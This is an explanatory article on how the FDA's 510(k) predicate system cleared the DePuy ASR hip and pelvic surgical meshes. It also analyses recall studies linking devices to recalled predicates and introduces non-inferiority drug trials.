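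The result would have depended on the hip chosen for comparison. Wright had compared the original Transcend with what it called the "Dobbs metal on metal cohort". This appears to be the group described in *Survivorship of total hip replacements*, who received 173 metal-on-metal hips between 1963 and 1972. After 11 years, 53 percent of those hips were still in place, compared with 88 percent of the metal-on-plastic hips at the same hospital after eight years.

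Surgeons removed the old metal hips at an average rate of 5.5 percent a year. At that rate, they would have removed about a quarter within five years, though the true figure was probably lower because loosening became more common with time. A hip with a 13 percent revision rate might therefore have been judged "no worse than" the old ones, even though it failed more than four times as often as the average modern hip.

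DePuy sponsored a clinical trial of the ASR XL, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Multi-Center Comparative Trial of the ASR-XL Acetabular Cup System vs. the Pinnacle*. It compared the ASR XL with the metal-on-metal Pinnacle, which came from the same product line as one of the ASR's predicates. Such a trial could show whether the ASR was worse than the Pinnacle, but not whether patients would have been better off with a plastic-lined cup.

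### Other regulators, the design and the company

Other countries accepted the ASR before the United States did. DePuy introduced the resurfacing version in 2003, and *Femoral diameter and stem type are independent risk factors for ARMD in the Large-headed ASR THR group* reports that a Finnish hospital was implanting ASR hips by March 2004. The FDA received DePuy's first application that month and took almost 17 months to clear it. The Institute of Medicine had noted that other countries with strong device markets did not rely on predicates, so the American rule can't explain why they accepted the hip. Those countries did have registries, which revealed the failure after thousands of operations.

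The design would have harmed patients whichever rule had allowed it onto the market. Which Medical Device's *Depuy ASR Hip Resurfacing* (2010) describes a cup shallower than half a sphere, which allowed more movement, and a narrow gap between ball and cup, meant to reduce wear. The ball can press close to the rim of a shallow cup, especially if the surgeon sets the cup at a steep angle, and this can increase wear. DePuy's public summary for the 2005 clearance lists the alloy, the coating and the diameters but not the depth of the cup or the width of the gap. A comparison based on the listed features could miss important differences.

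Surgical technique probably contributed, since the recall notice singled out patients whose cups sat at more than 45 degrees. But *Assessment of Patients with a DePuy ASR Metal-on-Metal Hip Replacement* (Fernández-Valencia, Gallart and colleagues, 2014) reported eight revisions among 83 ASR cups after an average of only 2.9 years, although every cup was at a correct angle. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (Jin, Ran and colleagues, 2019) reported that 18 of 74 hips at a Chinese hospital had needed revision after an average of just over seven years. Both series are small, but they suggest that surgical technique was not the only cause.

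DePuy's conduct made the harm worse. It withdrew the hip in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand", but did not recall it elsewhere until August 2010. In *Out of joint*, an investigation for the *British Medical Journal*, Cohen (2011) says the company had denied for years before the recall that the ASR had caused pain and disability. She argued that companies had too much control over the fate of their own devices and too much influence over surgeons. An earlier recall would have spared some patients, however the hip had reached the market.

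The comparison rule let DePuy sell a new design in the United States without showing how often it failed. In 2008 the rule also let the company add larger sizes of the ASR by citing the ASR itself, although the Australian registry had already reported problems with the product family. The FDA could have asked for clinical data, so the rule did not force it to accept so little evidence.

Congress had intended such a hip to go through PMA rather than 510(k). The FDA put the ASR in Class III in its clearance letters, and the device did not need a PMA only because metal-on-metal hips were among the old device types for which the FDA had not yet required one. Congress had told the agency in 1990 to set a schedule for dealing with these types, but 19 of them were still eligible for 510(k) in December 2012.

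After the recall, the FDA ordered the makers of metal-on-metal hips on May 6, 2011, to study hips already in use, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012). It then proposed requiring PMA for metal-on-metal total hips in January 2013 and issued the final order in February 2016. In a statement quoted by AAHKS, the American hip and knee surgeons' association, the FDA said there was too little evidence that general and special controls could provide reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. Companies that wanted to keep selling these hips had to file for PMA by May 18, 2016, almost six years after DePuy's recall.

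## Surgical mesh

Surgical mesh is a sheet of woven or knitted fibers, usually plastic, that a surgeon implants to strengthen weak tissue. While the chain behind DePuy's hip ended in a new design for the same joint, companies took mesh that surgeons used to repair hernias and sold it for a different part of the body.

The FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011) dates the use of surgical mesh for abdominal hernias to the 1950s. In the 1970s gynecologists began placing hernia mesh through the abdomen to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which weakened tissue lets the bladder, uterus or rectum bulge into the vagina. In the 1990s they began placing mesh through the vagina, both for prolapse and for stress urinary incontinence, the leaking of urine during physical activity. For incontinence the mesh forms a "sling" under the urethra. At first surgeons cut the mesh to shape themselves, and only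 later did manufacturers design products for use in the pelvis.

By 2010, about 300,000 American women a year were having surgery for prolapse. By industry estimates, a third of the operations used mesh, and in three-quarters of those, or about 75,000, surgeons inserted it through the vagina. Another 260,000 women had surgery for incontinence, and more than 80 percent of them received mesh through the vagina.

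### ProteGen and the products that cited it

In November 1996 the FDA cleared Boston Scientific's ProteGen, the first ready-made mesh for incontinence. The company's summary, which appears in Innolitics' *Surgical Fabrics*, lists five predicates, including Mersilene, a polyester hernia mesh from before 1976. The summary mentions tests comparing the new fabrics with the predicates, but no results from patients. In a report critical of the 510(k) pathway, the Office of Congressman Edward Markey (2012) wrote that Boston Scientific had relied on a 90-day rat study and on the mesh's use in heart and blood-vessel surgery.

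ProteGen was a polyester weave impregnated with cow collagen, which surgeons anchored to bone. Hundreds of women reported severe pain, infections and other injuries, and Boston Scientific recalled the product in 1999. *Biomaterials in urinary incontinence and treatment of their complications* also lists high rates of erosion, in which the mesh wears through the surrounding tissue, and abnormal openings between the urethra and the vagina.

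By then other companies were using ProteGen as a predicate. The FDA had cleared Ethicon's TVT (tension-free vaginal tape) on that basis in 1998. In 2003 it cleared Mentor's ObTape, whose chain of predicates also went back to ProteGen. Mentor withdrew ObTape in 2006 after reports of pain and erosion. The maker of another product, the In-Sling, cited both ProteGen and Vascutek's Gelseal as predicates. According to Innolitics, the maker described the In-Sling as identical to Gelseal in materials and manufacturing. ProteGen was presumably the predicate for its intended use, which would make this close to a split predicate, an arrangement the FDA now rejects.

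TVT turned out much better than its predicate, ProteGen. Ethicon based TVT on research with its own polypropylene hernia mesh, not on ProteGen's collagen-coated polyester. *Biomaterials in urinary incontinence* cites a meta-analysis that found erosion rates of 2.6 to 4.8 percent for TVT, compared with 7.7 percent for polyester and silicone slings. The comparison with ProteGen established that the FDA had already accepted a mesh for the same purpose, but it could not have predicted TVT's better results. The good evidence for TVT came from studies of TVT itself.

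### How a new part of the body passed as the same use

The FDA's regulation defines surgical mesh as material that reinforces "soft tissue or bone where weakness exists", and gives hernia repair as an example. Boston Scientific described ProteGen in almost the same words and added a list of procedures, including support for the urethra, repair of vaginal prolapse and reconstruction of the pelvic floor. ProteGen's predicates also reinforced weak soft tissue, so under this broad description the intended use was the same and use in the pelvis was only a new indication.

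The FDA's *Surgical Mesh for Treatment of Women with Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (2011), a briefing for its advisers, reviewed the agency's 168 clearances of pelvic meshes between 1992 and 2010 and found that their wording had shifted from general soft-tissue repair toward specific pelvic operations. The FDA counts Ethicon's Gynemesh PS, cleared in 2002, as the first ready-made mesh for prolapse, although Boston Scientific had listed vaginal prolapse among ProteGen's uses six years earlier. In 2004 the agency cleared the first prolapse kits, which added tools for inserting the mesh. Critics call this kind of gradual change "predicate creep", in which each step is small enough for a clearance but the last product can be very different from the first.

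The tests for pelvic mesh were still ones suited to hernia mesh. In guidance from 1999, the FDA asked manufacturers for the force needed to tear or burst the material. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* notes that the FDA did not ask for fatigue tests, and that little was known at the time about the mechanics of the pelvic floor. The FDA has acknowledged that it requested no original clinical studies for either prolapse or incontinence mesh.

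A burst test cannot show whether mesh will wear through the wall of the vagina. Later studies of patients found that this risk varied considerably with the type of operation. The figure for slings comes from the FDA's history of its work on pelvic mesh, and the other two come from its 2011 briefing.

| Operation | Women with mesh erosion | Time after surgery |
|---|---|---|
| Sling for incontinence | About 2% | 1 year |
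| Prolapse repair through the abdomen | 4% (median of studies) | Within 23 months |
| Prolapse repair through the vagina | 10.3% | Within 12 months |

These rates come from different studies and products, so they do not isolate the effect of where the mesh goes. But among the vaginal repairs, erosion was almost as common with grafts of biological tissue (10.1 percent) as with synthetic mesh (10.3 percent). This suggests that the operation mattered at least as much as the material, and the broad phrase about weak tissue did not distinguish between operations.

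### The ancestry of 77 meshes

Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the predicates of all 77 surgical meshes, for any part of the body, that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, going back as far as the public files allowed. Three files did not identify a predicate. The other 74 meshes typically cited a single predicate, and these predicates were on average about four and a half years old. But the new meshes had a median of 33 earlier devices in their ancestry, spread over about seven generations.

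They followed 771 links between 477 unique meshes. Almost all the devices could be traced back to six meshes from before 1976. One of these, Mersilene, had 183 descendants, meaning devices that cited it directly or through other devices.

Eleven meshes had more than 100 descendants each. Only three of them had public summaries, and none of those summaries contained clinical data. Two others were on sale before 1976, and the FDA's database had no summary for the remaining six. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the agency ever saw clinical data on these devices. For pelvic mesh, the FDA's own statement that it requested no clinical studies is stronger evidence than the summaries.

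Zargar and Carr also found three ancestor meshes that manufacturers had recalled for serious flaws in design or material: the Composix Kugel and two versions of PROCEED. Of the 74 new meshes, 12 (16 percent) descended from at least one of these, and five descended from all three.

The true number is probably higher. In 128 cases the researchers could not identify a device's predicates, usually because its summary was missing, so they could not count any recalled mesh further back in its ancestry. The three also do not include ProteGen, which appears in the study under the name Surgical Fabrics, with 103 descendants. The researchers looked up recalls in the FDA's online database, which may not go back to 1999.

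A mesh can descend from a recalled one without sharing its defect, as TVT shows, and Zargar and Carr accept that it is hard to measure how often flaws pass down a chain of predicates. Their simplest proposal was for the FDA to publish each device's full ancestry, so that a company could check for recalled devices further back than the immediate predicate. The ancestry would not show whether a new mesh was safe, but a reviewer could use it to see which earlier failures to ask about.

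### Why the recall left later clearances in place

Boston Scientific recalled ProteGen voluntarily, according to Scientific American. Because neither the FDA nor a court had issued an order against it, ProteGen remained a valid predicate that other companies could cite. Nearly all recalls are voluntary. Markey's office cites a government count of about 700 recalls a year from 2005 to 2009, none of them mandatory.

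The FDA told Markey's staff that when a new device had the same use and technology as its predicate, including the same design flaw, the agency could not refuse clearance based on its own view of the device's safety. The Congressional Research Service concluded that the FDA probably could not refuse a device on the grounds that its predicate had been recalled. The device industry disagreed, saying the agency could already reject a device that left safety questions unanswered.

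Even a mandatory recall of ProteGen would not have affected TVT. The FDA checks whether a predicate is valid only when it decides on the new device. After that, the new device's clearance no longer depends on the predicate. A recall would have stopped companies from citing ProteGen in new applications, but they could still have cited TVT, and no rule required the FDA to review TVT again. To take a descendant such as TVT off the market, the agency had to act against that device or reclassify its whole type.

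Markey proposed a law that would have let the FDA reject a device that repeated the flaw behind its predicate's recall. When a company recalled a device, the agency would also have had to review high-risk devices already on sale that traced their clearance back to it. Congress took a less direct approach in its 2012 device law, RAPS reported.

Reviewing the descendants is a better response than automatically canceling their clearances. Automatic cancellation would have removed TVT along with ProteGen, even though TVT used a different material and had better results. But the FDA would have struggled to find the descendants because of gaps in its data systems, which the Institute of Medicine had noted. The European Code of Practice for AI models has its own rule for a reference model that loses its status.

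### From warnings to the end of sales

In October 2008, after receiving more than 1,000 reports of problems in three years, the FDA warned doctors about pelvic mesh but described serious complications as rare. It withdrew that description in July 2011. Between 2008 and 2010 it had received another 2,874 reports, 1,503 of them about prolapse repairs and 1,371 about incontinence surgery. The FDA cautioned that publicity and wider use could account for some of the increase. Published studies were more informative. They found that about a tenth of women had erosion within a year of a vaginal prolapse repair with mesh, and that more than half of those whose synthetic mesh eroded needed surgery to remove it.

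Markey's report attributed at least seven deaths to mesh complications. The FDA had received seven reports of deaths after prolapse repairs with mesh, but on follow-up it linked only three to the procedure for placing the mesh, and none appeared to result from the mesh itself.

Prolapse mesh had benefits. *Surgical Updates in the Treatment of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* describes a randomized trial of 389 women with prolapse of the front vaginal wall. After a year, treatment had succeeded in 61 percent of those with mesh and 35 percent of those without, though the mesh group had more bladder injuries and bleeding. A 2016 review of trials found that women with mesh needed fewer repeat operations for prolapse. But when the reviewers also counted surgery for incontinence and exposed mesh, they found that women with mesh were 2.4 times as likely to need another operation.

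In January 2012 the FDA began ordering manufacturers to study prolapse meshes that were already on sale. By February 2013 it had issued 95 orders to 34 companies. Most of the companies stopped selling the mesh or changed its indication instead of completing a study. The FDA (2016) then required PMA for all mesh placed through the vagina to treat prolapse, effective January 5 of that year. Companies already selling such mesh had until July 5, 2018 to apply.

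That month the FDA ordered the last mesh for prolapse of the back vaginal wall off the market. Three products for the front wall remained, two from Boston Scientific and one from Coloplast. In February 2019 an advisory panel said that after three years mesh should work better than repair with the patient's own tissue and be about as safe. The FDA decided that the companies' data did not meet this standard. On April 16, 2019, two decades after the ProteGen recall, it refused all three applications and ordered both companies to stop selling the products.

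The companies still had to follow the women already in their studies. The final results, which the FDA reported in 2021 and 2022, showed similar effectiveness and safety with and without mesh after three years. The agency nevertheless held that the benefits of these products did not outweigh their risks. The basis for comparison had changed. Instead of matching another mesh, as under 510(k), a company now had to compare its mesh with an operation that left no permanent implant and carried no risk of mesh erosion. If both operations work equally well, the patient takes on the added risk of mesh without any added benefit.

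### Why incontinence slings stayed on the market

Brennan's headline, *FDA Halts All US Sales of Surgical Mesh* (2019), was broader than the FDA's order. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists (ACOG, 2019) explained to its members that the order did not apply to slings for incontinence or to prolapse mesh placed through the abdomen.

The FDA's advisers had recommended in 2011 that both stay in Class II. Clinical trials lasting up to a year had shown that full-length slings were safe and effective. They succeeded in about 70 to 80 percent of women, about the same rate as incontinence surgery without mesh. But slings can erode, a risk that surgery without mesh avoids, and in 2011 fewer studies had followed women for longer than a year.

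The evidence was weaker for mini-slings, a newer version that surgeons insert through a single cut. The FDA ordered seven manufacturers to study them. In April 2024 it reported that mini-slings worked as well as full-length slings over three years, with similar rates of complications and repeat surgery. A review of 30 randomized trials supported the same conclusion. Mini-slings were again being compared with an earlier product, but that product had been through its own clinical trials.

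## What recall records show about devices and their predicates

The DePuy hip and ProteGen are well known because they failed, so they can't show how often clearance by comparison goes wrong. Recall records cover tens of thousands of devices, and researchers have used them to study whether 510(k) devices fail more often than PMA devices and whether a device is more likely to fail if its predicate did.

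The FDA uses the term "recall" both for removing a product from the market and for correcting one that stays in use, for example with a new label. It puts a recall in Class I if there is a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, in Class II if any harm would probably be temporary or reversible, and in Class III if harm is unlikely. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) gives examples ranging from a bone putty that could catch fire during surgery to two laser consoles that lacked a danger symbol.

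### Counting recalls and counting devices

In 2011 Diana Zuckerman and colleagues counted 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in the FDA's most serious category. According to the review by Kramer and colleagues, 80 of them (71 percent) involved devices cleared through 510(k). Thirteen of these 80 involved high-risk Class III devices. Zuckerman's team argued that the FDA should require clinical trials for more devices. An FDA spokeswoman responded that most of the 19,000 510(k) devices in the study had had no problems (Claims Journal, 2011).

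To estimate the risk of a single device from the 71 percent, we also need to know how many devices came through each route. The Government Accountability Office counted about 12,100 cleared 510(k) submissions and about 170 approved original PMAs from 2003 to 2007. The 510(k) pathway therefore accounted for almost 99 percent of these devices but only 71 percent of the serious recalls. This suggests that a serious recall was less likely for a 510(k) device than for a PMA device, though the comparison is rough because the recall data and the GAO's count cover periods that only partly overlap.

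*Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compares recalls among all devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) or approved through an original PMA from 2008 to 2017, with follow-up to the end of 2019. It counts devices as well as recalls, because nearly a third of the recalled devices on each route were recalled more than once.

| | 510(k) | PMA |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
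| Devices with a recall | 3,012 | 84 |
| Share of all devices with a recall | 97.3% | 2.7% |
| Recall risk per device | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Devices with a Class I recall | 216 | 16 |
| Class I recall risk per device | 0.8% | 5.2% |

Almost all the recalled devices had come through 510(k), but PMA devices were two and a half times as likely to be recalled. Because older devices had had more time to be recalled, Dubin and colleagues compared hazards, the rates at which devices not yet recalled had their first recall. The hazard for PMA devices was 2.74 times that for 510(k) devices (95 percent confidence interval 2.19 to 3.44). For Class I recalls, it was 7.30 times as high (4.39 to 12.13). They estimated that nine years after reaching the market, 32 percent of PMA devices and 12.6 percent of 510(k) devices would have had at least one recall.

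### Why PMA devices have more recalls

Dubin and colleagues tested the hypothesis that 510(k) devices carry greater risk than PMA devices, and rejected it. Their result does not show that comparison is the safer kind of review, because the two pathways handle different devices. The FDA requires PMA for devices such as implantable pacemakers because a failure could kill the patient, while powered wheelchairs go through 510(k). To learn which review works better, we would need to know how often pacemakers would fail if the FDA cleared them by comparison.

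Heart and blood-vessel devices made up 37 percent of the PMA devices, but 45 percent of those with any recall and 11 of the 16 with a Class I recall. In orthopedics, by contrast, PMA devices had a lower recall rate than 510(k) devices. Only one of 24 had a recall, compared with about 11 percent of the 510(k) devices, though 24 devices are too few to settle anything. PMA devices are also studied more often after approval, which gives their makers a better chance of finding faults.

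The FDA's numbering system also inflates the PMA recall rate. A significantly changed 510(k) device gets a new number with its new clearance, but a PMA device keeps its original number through every supplement, so the FDA may record recalls of many versions under one PMA number.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose each version of a PMA device had the same 10.7 percent chance of a recall as a 510(k) device, and suppose the chances were independent. A PMA number covering three versions would then have at least one recall with probability

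$$1-(1-0.107)^3 \approx 0.29$$

That is slightly more than the 27.1 percent Dubin and colleagues observed. To match the Class I figure, a number would have to cover about seven versions. Earlier studies they cite found medians of 6.5 to 50 supplements per device. But many supplements are for small changes that would not need a new 510(k), so we cannot count each one as a new version.

This counting problem may explain why an earlier team found the opposite, that 510(k) devices were twice as likely as PMA devices to have a high-risk recall. The team counted nearly 6,000 PMA devices in nine years, while Dubin and colleagues found 310 in ten, so it had probably counted supplements as separate devices. The larger total lowered the rate of Class I recalls per PMA device to 0.45 percent.

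Supplements matter for safety as well as for statistics. Dubin and colleagues cite Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis, a wire that connects an implanted defibrillator to the heart, as a device recalled because of a change its maker had introduced through a supplement. The FDA put the recall in Class I. Companies often support supplements with weak clinical data or none, and a series of supplements can turn an approved device into something quite different, much as predicate creep does under 510(k). The strict first review gives little protection against a fault introduced in a later version.

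In a follow-up study, *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) found that one more supplement a year was associated with a 28 percent higher risk of any recall and a 32 percent higher risk of a Class I recall. The changes may have introduced faults, but a company may also file more supplements to fix a device that already has problems.

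Clinical trials before approval don't reliably predict which devices will fail. Craven (2026), in *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, reports on research that found serious recalls in more than a third of high-risk therapeutic devices approved over the last decade. Devices that had to undergo a study after approval were more likely to have serious recalls, but the researchers found few consistent links between recalls and the devices' features.

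### Devices whose predicates had recalls

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues, 2023) examined 156 devices cleared through the 510(k) pathway that had Class I recalls between 2017 and 2021. The researchers identified the predicates of 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44.1 percent) had cited a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Companies had used 104 of the 156 devices as predicates for 265 later devices, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

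These percentages come only from devices that failed, so they cannot show by themselves that recalled predicates are linked to failure. If 44 percent of trouble-free devices also had recalled predicates, there would be no link. Kadakia and colleagues therefore compared devices that cited recalled predicates with matched controls. The devices with recalled predicates were 6.40 times as likely to have a Class I recall later (95 percent confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

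Most devices with a recalled predicate would still not have a serious recall. Dubin and colleagues put the nine-year risk of a Class I recall at 0.9 percent for 510(k) devices in general. If the controls had the same risk, a ratio of 6.40 would mean a risk of about 6 percent for devices with a recalled predicate, roughly what Dubin and colleagues found for PMA devices.

According to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, only about a quarter of the recalled predicates had been recalled before the FDA cleared the next device. In the other cases, a reviewer who checked the predicate's record would have found no Class I recall.

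Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) started with cleared devices in general rather than with failures. For *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, they used a text-extraction algorithm to find the predicates of 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared from 2003 to 2018. Of these devices, 4,007 (11.4 percent) had a Class I or Class II recall by the end of 2020.

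Only 6.1 percent of the devices had cited predicates with an ongoing recall, and 0.8 percent had cited predicates with three or more. Devices in this last group were 9.31 percentage points more likely to be recalled than devices whose predicates had no ongoing recalls (95 percent confidence interval 2.84 to 15.77). The increase is large but applies to only about 280 devices. Even if the predicates had caused the whole increase, a rule against citing predicates with three or more ongoing recalls would have prevented only about 26 of the 4,007 recalls, or less than 1 percent.

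The age and number of predicates had smaller effects. Devices cited 2.6 predicates on average, and the newest was typically 3.6 years old. The probability of recall was 1.25 percentage points higher with a one standard deviation increase in the number of predicates, and 0.78 points lower with a one standard deviation increase in the age of the newest predicate. This supports the FDA's decision to drop its 2018 plan to steer companies toward newer predicates.

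The two teams drew different lessons from their results. Joseph Ross, one of Kadakia's co-authors, said that closing the "loophole" would reduce the risk of future recalls, according to Medical Xpress' *Loophole enables FDA approval of unsafe medical devices, study finds* (2023). His claim holds only if the choice of predicate causes at least some of the later recalls. Everhart and colleagues called their analysis exploratory. In a passage quoted by MedTech Dive, they wrote that regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing the rules on predicates.

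### The FDA's reply

The FDA disputed the findings on the day both studies appeared. In a statement carried by The Hill, it said it takes steps, which can include refusing clearance, to keep a device off the market if it relies on a recalled predicate and its maker has not dealt with the root cause of the recall. It also pointed to its guidance for companies, its stricter rules for accepting submissions and its standard templates for reviewers.

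This statement is hard to reconcile with what the FDA had told Edward Markey's staff about a decade earlier, that it could not reject a device for sharing its predicate's flaw. The agency may have since found ways to ask for more data in such cases, but it did not explain in the statement how its powers had changed.

The FDA also asked readers to compare the number of recalls, "less than 150 over 5 years", with the more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway, according to *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* (Herper, 2023). At roughly 3,000 clearances a year, clearing 120,000 devices would take about 40 years, so the agency was comparing five years of recalls with almost the whole history of 510(k). The low total is reassuring about the average device, but it doesn't answer Kadakia's finding that the risk is much higher for one group of devices than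 for others like them.

Eric Henry, who advises device companies at the law firm King & Spalding, raised a better objection. He told Schmitt (2023) that companies often recall a product to correct it, and that the corrected product may then be safe. A maker may also recall a predicate because of a change made after the new device copied it. In either case, the later device may not have the same fault.

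In an editorial quoted by FDAnews, Daniel Kramer and Robert Yeh of Harvard Medical School asked why the FDA would accept a predicate with an ongoing recall. Henry's point also applies here. There may be no reason to refuse a predicate recalled for a torn wrapper, but if the predicate is a pump recalled for delivering the wrong dose, the new maker ought to show that its own pump delivers the right one.

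### Longer chains and newer methods

Kadakia and Everhart looked mainly at direct predicates, but a flaw could come from an earlier ancestor. Zargar and Carr had traced the full ancestry of surgical meshes by hand. Pai (2021), in *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States*, used software to trace the ancestry of the 2,721 devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) in 2020. These devices and their ancestors formed a network of 10,576 devices. Many of these devices had only one or two predicates.

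Pai examined machines that give patients nitric oxide gas and found that every model then on sale descended from one that its maker had recalled for a design flaw. The FDA had classified that ancestor through De Novo. A device can therefore be a flawed predicate even if the agency examined evidence about the device itself, though the network does not show whether the later machines kept the flaw.

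Pai judged how closely devices resembled each other by comparing the wording of their public summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. One nitric oxide machine scored only 0.08 against its own predicate, although the FDA had found the two equivalent. Wording is evidently a poor guide to how similar the engineering is. This weakens a more reassuring result, that the descriptions of insulin pumps on sale did not closely match those of pumps with Class I recalls.

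Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, looked for points where a chain of predicates moves from one kind of product to another. They used the FDA's product codes, which group devices by use and technology. If a device and its predicate have different codes, that is a reason to check what changed. They applied this method to the Da Vinci Si, a surgical robot cleared in 2009, and found a network of 50 devices with 15 product codes. The robot's ancestors included ultrasonic scalpels, instruments that destroy tissue by freezing it, and a simple gauze dissector.

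The robot descends from several lines of earlier devices, combined into a new type of machine. Lefkovich and Rothenberg conclude that companies can make large technical jumps under 510(k) by combining features of well-understood devices. DePuy's hip developed in a similar way. A change of product code does not mean that the new device is dangerous, but reviewers can use it to quickly find the steps that need the most evidence.

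Language models can now extract more than predicate numbers from the files. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to process the public summaries of 1,227 AI-enabled devices. The model's choice of main predicate matched human annotations in 98 percent of cases. For other details, such as whether a company had changed the hardware, agreement averaged about 80 percent.

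The researchers then linked the devices to 1,841 reports of injuries, malfunctions and other problems. Recalls would have provided less data, since only 60 AI-enabled devices had any by November 2024, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). Devices whose main predicate had a recall received a first problem report at 6.49 times the rate of other devices (95 percent confidence interval 3.40 to 12.00). Devices with hardware changes had 2.54 times the rate of devices with no such changes, while devices with clinical testing had less than half the rate of those without it.

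The figure of 6.49 is close to Kadakia's 6.40, but Li and colleagues counted reports, which can be about minor malfunctions, while Kadakia and colleagues counted the most serious recalls. Li and colleagues also describe their analysis as exploratory. Their model allowed for differences between medical specialties, but not for who made a device or how many hospitals used it.

### Why recalls run in families

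The most worrying explanation is that a new device copies its predicate's design flaw. Only some faults can spread this way. Dhawan and colleagues list a recall of sutures because a machine had made holes in the packaging, and a competitor would not inherit that fault by citing the sutures as a predicate. In the follow-up study of PMA devices, the FDA had attributed 29 percent of all recalls and 53.5 percent of Class I recalls to design. If 510(k) devices are similar, inherited flaws could explain a good part of the link that Kadakia found, because that study counted only Class I recalls. Researchers could test this by checking whether a device and its predicate were recalled for the same root cause.

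But some kinds of device are riskier than others. Manufacturers of infusion pumps cite earlier infusion pumps as predicates, and manufacturers of wound dressings cite earlier wound dressings, so a risky type will have recalls in every generation. Dhawan and colleagues found that recall rates differ by type even within one field. They followed 3,194 plastic surgery devices that the FDA cleared through 510(k) from 2008 to 2023. Of these, 6.2 percent had recalls, compared with 11.4 percent of all other 510(k) devices. The rate was 4.1 percent for lasers and similar equipment, 10.8 percent for mesh and related tissue products, and 14.6 percent for implants and fixation devices, although this last group had only 41 devices.

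We can use Dubin and colleagues' figures to estimate how strong a link such differences could create on their own. Among 510(k) devices, 3.4 percent of those in anesthesia had a Class I recall, compared with 0.1 percent in orthopedics. Suppose that every device cites a predicate from its own specialty and that recalls occur at random within each specialty. Let $n_s$ be the number of devices in specialty $s$, and $p_s$ the share with a Class I recall. For a device with a recalled predicate, the chance of a Class I recall is then

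$$\frac{\sum_s n_s p_s^2}{\sum_s n_s p_s}$$

This comes to about 1.7 percent, compared with 0.76 percent for a device whose predicate had no such recall. The ratio is 2.2, even though no device in the calculation inherited anything from its predicate. Grouping devices more narrowly than by specialty would probably give a higher ratio. Kadakia's matched controls remove this effect only to the extent that the controls were the same type of device as those with recalled predicates.

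The link could also come from the manufacturer. Companies often cite their own earlier products, so a device and its predicate may come from the same factory and the same engineers. If quality control is poor, both may be recalled for unrelated reasons. The Da Vinci Si's record fits this explanation. Lefkovich and Rothenberg list 98 recalls for the robot and its ancestors, all in Class II and all for products of its maker, Intuitive Surgical. However, many of the ancestors made by other companies are much older, and the FDA's online records may not cover their early years. A better test would compare devices from the predicate's maker with competitors' devices that cite the same recalled predicate.

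Closer surveillance could produce the same pattern. A popular device generates more reports than one that few hospitals buy, and its successor is likely to be popular too. After a recall, the company and the FDA may also look more closely at related products. Li and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. Devices with a recalled predicate had more reports of every kind, including hardware, software and human error. The increase was even larger when the predicate had received problem reports (9.19 times the rate) than when it had been recalled. Wide use or diligent reporting could raise all kinds of report at once, but a single inherited defect probably would not.

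Recalls are also an imperfect measure of harm. Dubin and colleagues point out that DePuy's hip did far more damage than a surgical stapler cleared in the same year, although the hip's recall was Class II and the stapler's was Class I. A study limited to Class I recalls would leave the hip out. Bayer withdrew Essure, a permanent birth-control implant, without a formal recall, so it does not appear in the recall counts.

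These records don't show how much of the sixfold risk comes from inherited flaws. Probably not all of it does, since recall rates vary so much between types of device. A reviewer can still treat a recalled predicate as a reason to ask for more evidence, because it is associated with higher risk whatever the cause. As Zuckerman told Herper, the problem is "relatively easy to identify".

The case for banning recalled predicates is weaker. A ban would prevent harm only where the new device would otherwise have copied the flaw. It would also have missed about three-quarters of the predicates in Kadakia's study, because they were recalled after the later device was cleared. Those cases need monitoring after clearance. Henry was not alarmed by the studies but still advised companies to keep watching their predicates, and the devices further up the chain, for as long as those products remain on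 the market.

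## Non-inferiority drug trials and the adding up of small losses

Substantial equivalence has no set figure for how much worse a new device may be than its predicate. For some drugs, the FDA accepts a non-inferiority trial, which requires the company to choose such a figure before the results are in. We can then calculate how far a series of products could decline if each one were allowed to be that much worse than the one before.

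### How a drug passes

A company normally tests a new drug against a placebo. But when an existing drug prevents death or lasting injury, withholding it would be unethical, so some patients get the existing drug and the others get the new one. The company can try to prove that its drug works better or, in a non-inferiority trial, only that it is not much worse. A slightly weaker drug may still be worth having if it is safer, cheaper or easier to take.

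The non-inferiority margin, $M$, is the largest loss that still counts as "not much worse". Let $C$ be the share of patients for whom the current drug works and $T$ the share for the new one. The company calculates a 95 percent confidence interval for the loss, $C-T$, and the new drug passes if the upper end of the interval is below $M$. With a margin of 10 points, an interval from −3 to 7 passes and one from −3 to 13 fails. An interval from 2 to 8 also passes, even though the trial has shown that the new drug is worse. The FDA's guidance on these trials, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), includes such a case among its examples of success.

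The burden of proof is on the company, because a drug fails if its trial is too small to give a narrow confidence interval. D'Agostino, Massaro and Sullivan (2003), in *Non-inferiority trials*, give the example of two antibiotics that each cure 70 percent of patients. A trial comparing them needs about 400 patients with a 15-point margin and about 900 with a 10-point margin.

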